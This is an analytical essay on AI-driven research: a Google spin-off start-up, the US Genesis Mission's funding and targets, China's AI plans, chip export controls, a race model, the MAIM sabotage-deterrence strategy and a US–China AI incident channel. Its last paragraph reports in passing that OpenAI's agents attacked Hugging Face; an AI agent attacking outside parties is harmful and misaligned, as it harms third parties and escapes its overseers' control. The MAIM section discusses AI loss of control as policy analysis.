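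In software, the best-funded customers are also competitors, so a start-up has to offer them something better than they can build for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic already use their own agents for AI research, and 鲍 compares Discovery Loop's plan to Claude Science, a project that Anthropic announced in June. Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops*, a profile of a similar start-up called Core Automation, argues that Google DeepMind is a threat because its AlphaEvolve system can work in a closed loop, generating ideas for algorithms, testing them inside Google and feeding them back into Google's models and infrastructure. Google has already used AlphaEvolve to improve its data centers, chip design and AI training.

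Licensing a machine-learning discovery is also hard, because the discovery may be a short description of a better training method. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge the value of information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Discovery Loop could show customers the improvement without revealing the method, or keep the method to itself and sell models trained with it. Selling models would put it in direct competition with the frontier labs.

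Discovery Loop's legal form could lower its appropriability further. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company leaves the team free to make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). If the company gave away an important medical discovery, the public might gain enormously while the company's appropriability, *a* in the investors' formula, fell.

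### Why Google funds people who leave

Google is helping to fund Discovery Loop, though the two companies could end up competing in machine learning and chip design. Pichai describes Google as a founding investor and cloud partner that will also work with the start-up on a research framework for machine-learning systems (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). GeekWire reports that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year.

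Google could gain much more from Discovery Loop than its stake is worth. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, so a discovery that let it do the same work with 1 percent less spending would save $2 billion a year, more than Discovery Loop's seed round. Google could benefit from this through the research partnership even if its shares in the company never made money. It also gains a cloud customer that may need far more compute later.

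If Google had not invested, it would probably have lost the founders anyway, with no share in their work. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that both left within the same week. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, but both researchers now work for companies whose models compete with Gemini.

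Google may also have found it hard to give them what they wanted. Ghemawat said that Google's infrastructure suits consumer apps and advertising, and that research needs very different infrastructure. A large company could build a separate system for one team, but it would have to take engineers and chips from products that already earn money.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 4 percent on the day of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), although Google described the parting as friendly. Dean's departure can't account for the whole fall, because Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind on the same day, and the next flagship Gemini model was already late. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that two Gemini co-leads quit on the day Google named a new head of Gemini development.

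These departures weaken the strategic part of the invention claim. Researchers who move bring years of knowledge about which ideas failed, and this can save a new employer a lot of compute even if they never reveal a trade secret. Founders who can raise over a billion dollars within months also have much more bargaining power with their old employers. A lab may have to offer more compute or freedom to keep them, and it still can't prevent a rival from learning some of what they know.

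Access to chips gives the large companies a stronger hold over start-ups. Dean's team could leave Google, but it still relies on Google's computers. If automated research succeeds, each researcher will direct many more experiments, so compute is likely to become scarcer relative to people. Discovery Loop's independence may then depend more on the price and quantity of compute it can get after the first year than on its 43 employees.

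## The Genesis Mission, the US government's program for AI in science

A government can gain from a discovery without owning it, so it can pay for research that would never repay a start-up's investors. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up American science with AI. The program is led by the Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories have supercomputers, particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources that few companies could afford.

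*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House order, compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It requires the department to build a platform that joins supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and laboratories where AI can direct experiments. It gives the department 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order provides no money, and much of it is "subject to available appropriations".

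The program's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from the Energy Department. The order mentions only multiplying the return on public investment in research.

### How a project would pass through the platform

The platform has two main parts, according to the Department of Energy's slides for applicants. The American Science Cloud gives researchers one place to find data and models and use them on the laboratories' computers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds software that many projects can reuse, such as tools for preparing data and evaluating models.

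Suppose a university team wants to find a strong magnet that needs no rare-earth metals. It could apply for a Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. After passing security checks and receiving computing time, the team would search the cloud's catalog for measurements of known magnets and use them to train an existing model further. An agent might then use the model to screen 100,000 possible materials, simulate the best 500 in detail on a supercomputer and send the best ten to a robotic laboratory. The laboratory would make and measure them, and the results, including the failures, would improve the model for the next round. Brian Spears, the program's technical director, calls such cycles "closed, self-reinforcing loops" in GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

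After six months, or nine with an extension, the department decides whether the team may compete for a Phase II award of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The team must provide a quantitative assessment of its "AI advantage", meaning whether the new way of working is on course to transform what researchers can do. Teams that have already reached this point can apply directly for Phase II.

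Asking for numbers this early is useful, but the teams assess themselves, and a Phase II award is worth 8 to 30 times as much as the first award. This gives them a strong reason to compare AI with a weak version of the old method. The department would learn more by giving a second team the same budget and the usual tools on at least a few projects.

### How much of the money is new

| Announced | Amount | Where it comes from |
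|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | Energy Department budget, plus a July 2025 law |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly the Energy Department's regular budget |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Companies and other partners, partly as credits and model access |

The July total may include some of the Energy Department's earlier awards, so adding the rows together could overstate the program's size.

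The first $320 million funds the cloud, the models consortium, 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 awards for preparing data and developing models, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that the cloud received $40 million and the consortium $30 million. The department had opened some of the competitions for these awards in 2024, before the program existed.

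The clearest source of new money is the July 2025 tax and spending law, which added $150 million for the department's scientific AI models and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons. If all $150 million went to the first two rounds, it would cover about a quarter of their $613 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that broadly supports the program, agrees that most of the money for these rounds came from regular appropriations. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, also does not count the March call as new investment.

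Most of the $5 billion also seems to be redirected. Scientific American reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The Defense Department's share is about $1.5 billion, based on figures in an American Institute of Physics (AIP) report. Agencies might have spent some of this money on AI research anyway.

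The administration has proposed cuts of a similar size. Its 2027 budget request would reduce the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13 percent to $7.14 billion, as Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. It would also cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Together, the cuts would total $5.9 billion in one year, more than the commitments Kratsios announced, which cover at least two years.

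Congress may not agree to these cuts. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* proposed a similar cut a year earlier, from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion, but the baseline for the 2027 request is still about $8.2 billion. Senate appropriators have proposed modest increases for NSF and NASA science in 2027, while the House has not. The two chambers face a December 11 deadline.

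The same request includes $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would support the program's supercomputers. The money would come from funds Congress had already set aside for hydrogen projects, but the House subcommittee responsible left it out of its bill. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who runs the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Gil thinks the effort will last only if Congress appropriates more for research and passes a bipartisan law establishing the program.

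Redirecting money to AI projects can still increase the number of discoveries if those projects achieve more than the work they replace. An overall cut is harder to make up for. If research output is proportional to money times productivity, a 13 percent cut requires the remaining research to become 15 percent more productive to keep output the same. That would take two years at the rate the department is aiming for.

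### What would count as doubling

Doubling research productivity in ten years means growth of 7.2 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US had been halving about every 13 years, or falling by roughly 5 percent a year. If that trend continued, productivity would be at 59 percent of today's level in ten years. For productivity to double, AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been, an improvement of 13 percent a year.

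Officials also describe the target in different ways. Gil wants to double the productivity and impact of all US research and development, which costs about a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to doubling research output. A country could double its output by spending twice as much, with no gain in productivity. It could also raise productivity while reducing output. For example, if the weakest quarter of projects produces 5 percent of the results, canceling them raises productivity by 27 percent and lowers output by 5 percent.

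Gil's version is extremely ambitious for a program of this size. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be half a percent of the trillion dollars he wants to make twice as productive. Researchers the program does not fund would have to produce nearly all of the doubling, most likely by copying its methods or using its data.

When a member of Congress asked how to assess the program, Gil listed four measures: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. All four could improve a great deal without science becoming more productive. The order does require a yearly report to the president on outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances", but it does not require the department to publish the report. The first is due on November 24, 2026.

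None of these statements gives a unit of scientific output or a starting value, so nobody could use them to tell whether productivity rose by 7 percent in the first year. Papers are simple to count, but AI can make them easier to write without making them more useful. Total factor productivity is closer to what economists mean by progress, but it changes for many reasons besides scientific discoveries, and a discovery may take years to affect it.

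Some of the individual challenges have better targets. The one for nuclear energy aims to build reactors at least twice as fast and to cut operating costs by more than half. The one for the power grid aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times as fast and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity. The department's slides give the target for that improvement as "up to 10 percent", but IFP's summary gives it as "at least" 10 percent. An improvement of 1 percent would meet only the first version.

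The grid target also shows how much of a speed-up can be lost before it reaches customers. A utility that plans a power line in a day still has to get permits and build the line. Gil told Congress that AI models can be 100 to 10,000 times as fast as traditional systems, and warned that if an adversary adopted them first, "They'll be 1,000x better". Faster models would not make the adversary 1,000 times better if other steps in the work stayed slow.

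Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a different argument about competition with China. He thinks the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most widely through research and production, which may not be the one with the best models. If he is right, the most valuable part of the program may be its training. Gil's goals include 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade, a quantum computer by 2028 that corrects its own errors, and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). It would be much easier to check whether a fusion plant works than to establish how much AI contributed to it.

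### What the first year produced

*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a Department of Energy fact sheet for the mission's first anniversary, opens with 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and a first supercomputer. These are all inputs to research, but they do show that the department moved quickly and that scientists wanted to take part. The March call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and the department had selected 278 of them by July, or about one in 18.

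The supercomputer, called Lux, entered the November ranking of the world's fastest at number 14, as Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chipmaker AMD. Lockwood calls Lux modest, at about 10,000 AI chips. Amazon's chief executive says the company installs a chip about every 14 seconds, and at that rate it would install 10,000 in less than two days.

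Universities lead 168 of the 278 July projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest project is Prometheus, which will use AI to help design, license, build and run nuclear reactors. It has $60 million in federal funding, and The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that the team has raised more than $200 million from industry partners and $30 million in private capital. Companies have put up nearly four dollars for every federal dollar, which suggests that they expect to save time or money on real reactors.

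In October, the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million in total. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, describes the projects. For example, a team led by the University of California San Diego will make the database of RNA structures five times as large, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a simulation of its demonstration fusion machine.

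Most of the reported research is at a similar stage. Savannah River National Laboratory is using AI to study the gases that escape when it turns nuclear waste into glass, because understanding them could let the process run longer between stoppages. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is using AI and simulations to explore designs for fusion plants. The directors of both laboratories described expected benefits but gave no figures for gains so far.

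It is too early to fault the program for this. The department chose its first projects on July 22, 2026, and still had to negotiate the awards, so even a team that started that day would not reach its six-month decision until late January 2027. Those decisions could provide the first evidence from many fields at once, especially if the department publishes the projects that failed.

Even then, it will be hard to tell what the program itself caused. IFP notes that the original challenges drew largely on existing work at the national laboratories. The department's slides for applicants listed Prometheus and a particle-accelerator project called MOAT as work already under way, and both later received awards from the call. If MOAT succeeds, the Genesis Mission may have sped it up, expanded it or only given it a new label. The department could better estimate the program's effect by comparing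 the progress of applicants it narrowly rejected with that of teams it narrowly accepted.

### Why the government might do this, and how it could do it better

The best argument for public funding is that research has large spillovers. For example, Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, and Google DeepMind later trained AlphaFold on it. A company that had paid for those measurements would have had little reason to share them with competitors, and nobody could have estimated their value to AI decades in advance.

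The government also has data and instruments that others cannot easily copy. The Energy Department has eight decades of nuclear records, many of them still on paper or film. NASA has more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program. Some of the work, such as research on nuclear weapons, has to stay within the government for security reasons.

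IFP accepts this case but thinks the program is trying to do too much. It points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission had 26 challenges when IFP wrote its critique. IFP wants the department to choose a handful whose results it can measure and explain to the public, such as how much cheaper nuclear cleanup will become. It also wants the department to decide whether its priority is solving these problems or building a platform for all scientists, since the two need different staff and equipment.

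The department has since done the opposite, increasing the number of challenges to 33. This is partly reasonable, because nobody knows in advance where AI will help most, and small trials are a cheap way to find out. If the $250 million that Gil announced for research awards in July covered the 278 projects, those other than Prometheus would average about $690,000 each. IFP also acknowledges a political reason. A short list would favor some laboratories over others, and members of Congress might not support a program that does nothing for their state. But funding many projects makes more sense for the small first awards than for the large second ones, where it could leave every project short of money.

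IFP also recommends that the department build only the parts of the platform that companies are unlikely to supply, of which data is the clearest example. Companies already lead in AI models and spend far more on computing, and start-ups such as Periodic Labs have raised a lot of money for automated laboratories. A government-built model might still be worthwhile if the department released it openly or trained it on knowledge that only the national laboratories have.

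Other critics worry about what the program will displace. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomes the new awards but not the proposed 55 percent cut to the NSF, which has supported AI research for decades. Adrian Cho, a science journalist, reports fears that a reorganization could shrink the Office of Science into an "office of misfit research" for subjects outside AI, quantum computing and fusion. In August, Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report* (2026) covered similar complaints about a White House plan that Kratsios released alongside the July funding. These critics have a good argument even if AI greatly speeds up research, because some fields still lack the data and instruments that AI needs, and ordinary research grants pay for both.

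*The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the program a bet on both AI and the government's ability to coordinate. Coordination may be harder than the AI, because 20 agencies now take part, each with its own rules for data and security.

### What the AI companies gain

At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with the department. According to IFP, members of the program's consortium contribute computing, AI tokens or expertise, and receive access to the department's data, scientists and facilities. National laboratories are useful partners for an AI lab that wants to automate research, because their scientists have hard problems and can tell when an answer is wrong.

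The contributions cost the companies less than the announced totals. Google promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. If supplying a dollar's worth of these costs Google 40 cents, the pledge costs it $16 million. Microsoft committed $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The $60 million total equals about three hours of Microsoft's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

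Credits can also lead to later sales. A team that spends three years building its software around Microsoft's cloud may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out, and by then it may have a larger budget. The government is already a big customer, and PYMNTS reports that Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers. So the companies could profit from the program even if it produces few inventions.

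If the program produces many discoveries, the public's share of the benefits will depend on who owns them. The order requires the Energy Department to set policies on ownership and licensing, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Generous terms would attract more partners but could leave the public paying twice, once for the research and again for the product. IFP recommends ensuring that federally funded scientists gain access to private tools and knowledge, so that the program does more than hand data and money to industry.

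### Programs in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union have similar programs with much smaller budgets. The UK government published its *AI for Science Strategy* in November 2025 with up to £137 million of funding. It aims for researchers to be able to get new drugs ready for human trials within 100 days by 2030, a target that is easier to check than a doubling of productivity. In the same month, the European Commission used €107 million from the Horizon Europe research program to launch a pilot of RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which pools computing, data and expertise for scientists across the EU. At the exchange rates of the time, the two sums totaled about $305 million, slightly less than the Genesis Mission's first round of awards. The comparison leaves out other public spending on AI research, such as the €600 million that the Commission plans to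 spend from Horizon Europe on scientists' access to computing.

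## China, the United States and the contest over research AI

Britain and the European Union have fairly small programs for AI in science, but China plans to put AI into nearly every part of its economy. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, three months before Trump created the Genesis Mission. Science and technology come first among the plan's six fields. Many people in Washington believe China is racing to build its own AI system for inventing, and much of US policy on AI and chips makes sense only if a small lead in that race could become permanent.

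### What China's plans contain

In the section on science, the State Council asks researchers to use AI to speed up major discoveries, which it calls going "from zero to one". It wants large scientific models, shared datasets and AI upgrades to big research facilities. It also wants companies to turn discoveries into products faster, which it calls going "from 1 to N". The other five fields are industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation.

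The plan's main numerical targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The State Council counts AI-powered smartphones among these devices, so China could meet both targets even if AI made no discoveries.

The current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the first since the US and its partners began restricting China's access to advanced chips, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced fields. The plan itself applies those measures to six areas that planners consider critical or weak: chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not among them.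 AI comes first in a separate list of frontier research fields, but even there the first task is to develop better AI chips.

China's government raised its science budget by 10 percent to 426 billion yuan (about $60 billion) in 2026. China's five-year plan aims to increase research and development spending by over 7 percent, according to the IEA's *15th Five Year Plan* (2026). If that is a yearly rate, spending would rise by at least 40 percent in five years. These figures cover all research, so they are a poor guide to how much China will spend on AI.

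Most of China's leading general-purpose models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, while Huawei designs the country's main AI chips. State-backed laboratories also build models for science, such as Intern-S1, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025.

### An inventing system or wide use

The official documents mostly support the view that China wants AI in wide use. They set adoption targets, and *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a follow-up plan for factories that CSET translated into English, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises for other companies to learn from. This fits Jeffrey Ding's view that wide use of AI matters more than having the best models.

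China's support for open-source AI also suggests that its government does not expect its best model to produce a decisive advantage, since it would then have good reason to keep that model secret. The State Council wants models and tools that are open to the world, and it proposes that universities give students course credit for contributing to them. But open release is also a sensible strategy for labs that are behind and want users, and Chinese labs could stop doing it if they took the lead.

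The evidence that China is pursuing AI that can invent comes mainly from its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going further, to a superintelligence that improves itself. China's five-year plan encourages work on paths toward general AI, but only in a single clause with no deadline. It also provides for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters.

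China could be running a secret program outside its published plans, but it would need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide from satellites. Researchers at Epoch AI searched China's main data-center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is small by US standards. That makes a crash program on the American scale unlikely for now. It is weaker evidence of what China would do with more chips, because a country that can't get enough of them would also naturally favor wide use of efficient models.

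### How a small lead could become decisive

The case for racing has four steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so the leading country's advantage in AI grows.
2. Better AI invents better weapons, or ways to disable the other side's.
3. The leader puts these inventions to use before its rival can copy or counter them.
4. The leader uses its advantage to stop the rival from ever catching up.

The follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in their progress grows. The table shows this for two countries' labs that follow the same path without copying each other. It uses the first section's figures for AI research (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a first doubling of software quality in 4.5 months) and the same assumptions, that AI does all the research and nothing else slows it down.

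| Months from start | Speed of progress | Leader's advantage if follower is six months behind | Leader's advantage if follower is two months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 2.0× | 1.3× |
| 12 | 2.7× | 4.9× | 1.9× |
| 17 | 9.5× | 35× | 5.9× |

If a six-month lead initially makes the leader's software twice as good as its rival's, the leader's software is 35 times as good a year and a half later. If λ/β is below 1, which the estimates allow, the advantage shrinks instead.

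A follower does much better if it can copy the leader's methods in two months. Methods now spread through published papers, open models, researchers who change jobs, and distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. But a lab can distill only a model it can use. If the leader kept its best system in-house and used it only for research, followers would lose this source just as the lead began to matter most, and they would have to rely on spies or their own ideas.

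New weapons take much longer to build than software. Suppose each country needs five years to bring a new aircraft into service and then builds 100 a year. A six-month lead gives the first country 50 more aircraft than its rival, which is useful but hardly decisive. The rival also has five years to notice the program, steal the design or improve its air defenses.

Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for a lead of months in AI to become a serious military advantage, because an attacker can use a flaw in a computer system on the day AI finds it. A country with much better AI might find thousands of flaws at once. Its rival could use weaker AI to repair its own systems, but it would have to find the same flaws first.

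Even then, the leader would have a decisive advantage only if it could prevent nuclear retaliation. It might try to disrupt the rival's command systems, but it could not safely test the attack beforehand, and a few surviving submarines could destroy the leader's cities. So a lead could matter a great deal in espionage, cyberattacks and conventional war without letting one country dictate terms to the other.

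### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between leading US and Chinese models range from a few months to a year. Chan and colleagues cite a four-month lag for open models, which is a rough guide to the gap because many of the best open models are Chinese. Amodei puts the US lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Parekh describes a lead of three to six months that is stretching to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and all of these estimates depend on the abilities compared. They may also understate the gap if US labs have much stronger unreleased models.

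The gap in computing is far larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger with the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the type, size and number of cooling units on each Horinger building to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power their computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

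They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. A 910C does about 76 percent as much work as Nvidia's H100 chip, so the site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2. The 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

One site may not represent a whole country, but Huawei's total output is also small. By the end of March 2026, it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, which together would have about three-fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

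Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to narrow the memory gap to 11-fold in 2028, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei, unless Huawei can get memory from abroad.

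With so few chips, Chinese labs should be much further behind than they are. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a lab with a fourteenth of its rival's compute would match the rival's model after about 2.4 years (ln 14 / ln 3). The observed lag is well under half of that. The calculation is crude because labs do not devote an entire site to one training run, but Chinese labs have clearly found other ways to keep up. Parekh names smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers outside China, and distillation of US models.

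### A Manhattan Project and chip controls

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the decisive-lead argument to Congress, which it advises. In its annual report, the commission recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. It proposed giving leading AI, cloud and data-center companies long-term contracts and giving the project top priority for supplies.

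The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered very little evidence that China's government was in such a race. Chinese plans published since then lend his objection more support. A US program meant to win the race could also start one, if Chinese leaders took it as proof that the Americans expected a decisive advantage. The US government also compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but it did not adopt the commission's goal.

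Chip controls have had a greater effect. The US has expanded them unevenly since October 2022. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the system. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that opposes loosening the controls, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

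The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centers that already provide such computing have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licenses, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

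"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the capacity at Horinger. A Chinese company could still rent enough to run an ordinary business, but not to train a frontier model. It couldn't easily avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule adds up the performance of data centers that share work over a network.

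US labs have been cutting off distillation at the same time, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The combined effect could be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If releases took 12 months and each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. A lab that started four months behind would be 16 months behind after two years. The delay would be smaller if Moonshot put more improvements into each release or obtained more chips from Huawei.

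The controls also harm the US. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips are worse, and the extra sales help pay for its next designs. They also slow Chinese research on medicines and materials that Americans might have benefited from. These harms are worth accepting if a lead in research AI builds on itself and results in weapons. Otherwise, the US gives up sales and discoveries for an advantage that lasts only as long as China's chip shortage.

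### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A country that fears falling behind could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, base a strategy on this possibility. They call the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

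Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds and endanger everyone if it loses control of the system. The state could start by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. If each country knows that the other would do this, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Their strategy combines this threat of sabotage with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen the US economy and its chip supply.

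Whether the threat of sabotage deters a country from bidding for dominance depends on how likely the sabotage is to work and how much damage it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country gains 50 from a successful bid and loses 30 from a sabotaged one. If the probability of effective sabotage is q, the bid's expected value is 50(1 − q) − 30q, which is negative only when q is above about 0.63. If the country keeps copies of its models and spreads its work over many sites, it may lose only 5 from sabotage, and the expected value is then negative only when q is above about 0.91.

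One of the main objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that sabotage can destroy chips but can't erase what researchers have learned. Defenders of MAIM can reply that repeated delays may be enough, and that large data centers are expensive and slow to replace. That reply would be much weaker if better algorithms let a country do the same research on a few thousand chips instead of at the enormous sites frontier AI now needs.

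Critics also doubt that a state could tell when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a lab automating its own research may look from the outside like a lab doing ordinary work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer limits, set early enough for others to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence agencies can learn a lot from labs with weak security and many employees, and that deterrence has worked before without exact limits. They are probably right that spies could detect a very large project, but it is less clear that spies could do so in time if most of the advantage appears in the last few months, as in the table above.

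Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and warned of escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, possibly after guessing wrongly about what is happening inside a data center. Supporters answer that states would begin with covert steps well short of bombing, and that an unrestrained race is dangerous too. But a country whose training run failed might not know whether the cause was sabotage or a software bug.

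MAIM also works only if governments believe that a lead could be decisive. A Chinese government that mainly wants AI in factories and phones has little reason to risk a war over an American training run. Chip controls could change that, because the further China falls behind, the more it may come to see sabotage as its only way to stop the US.

### The incident hotline

The two governments took a much smaller step in September 2026, when Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next talks were due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up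 work on military crisis communications.

On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks with China would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wants each country to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models.

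Such a warning could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American lab's agents attacked a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick message would give them another explanation and perhaps technical details to help them stop the attack. They would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

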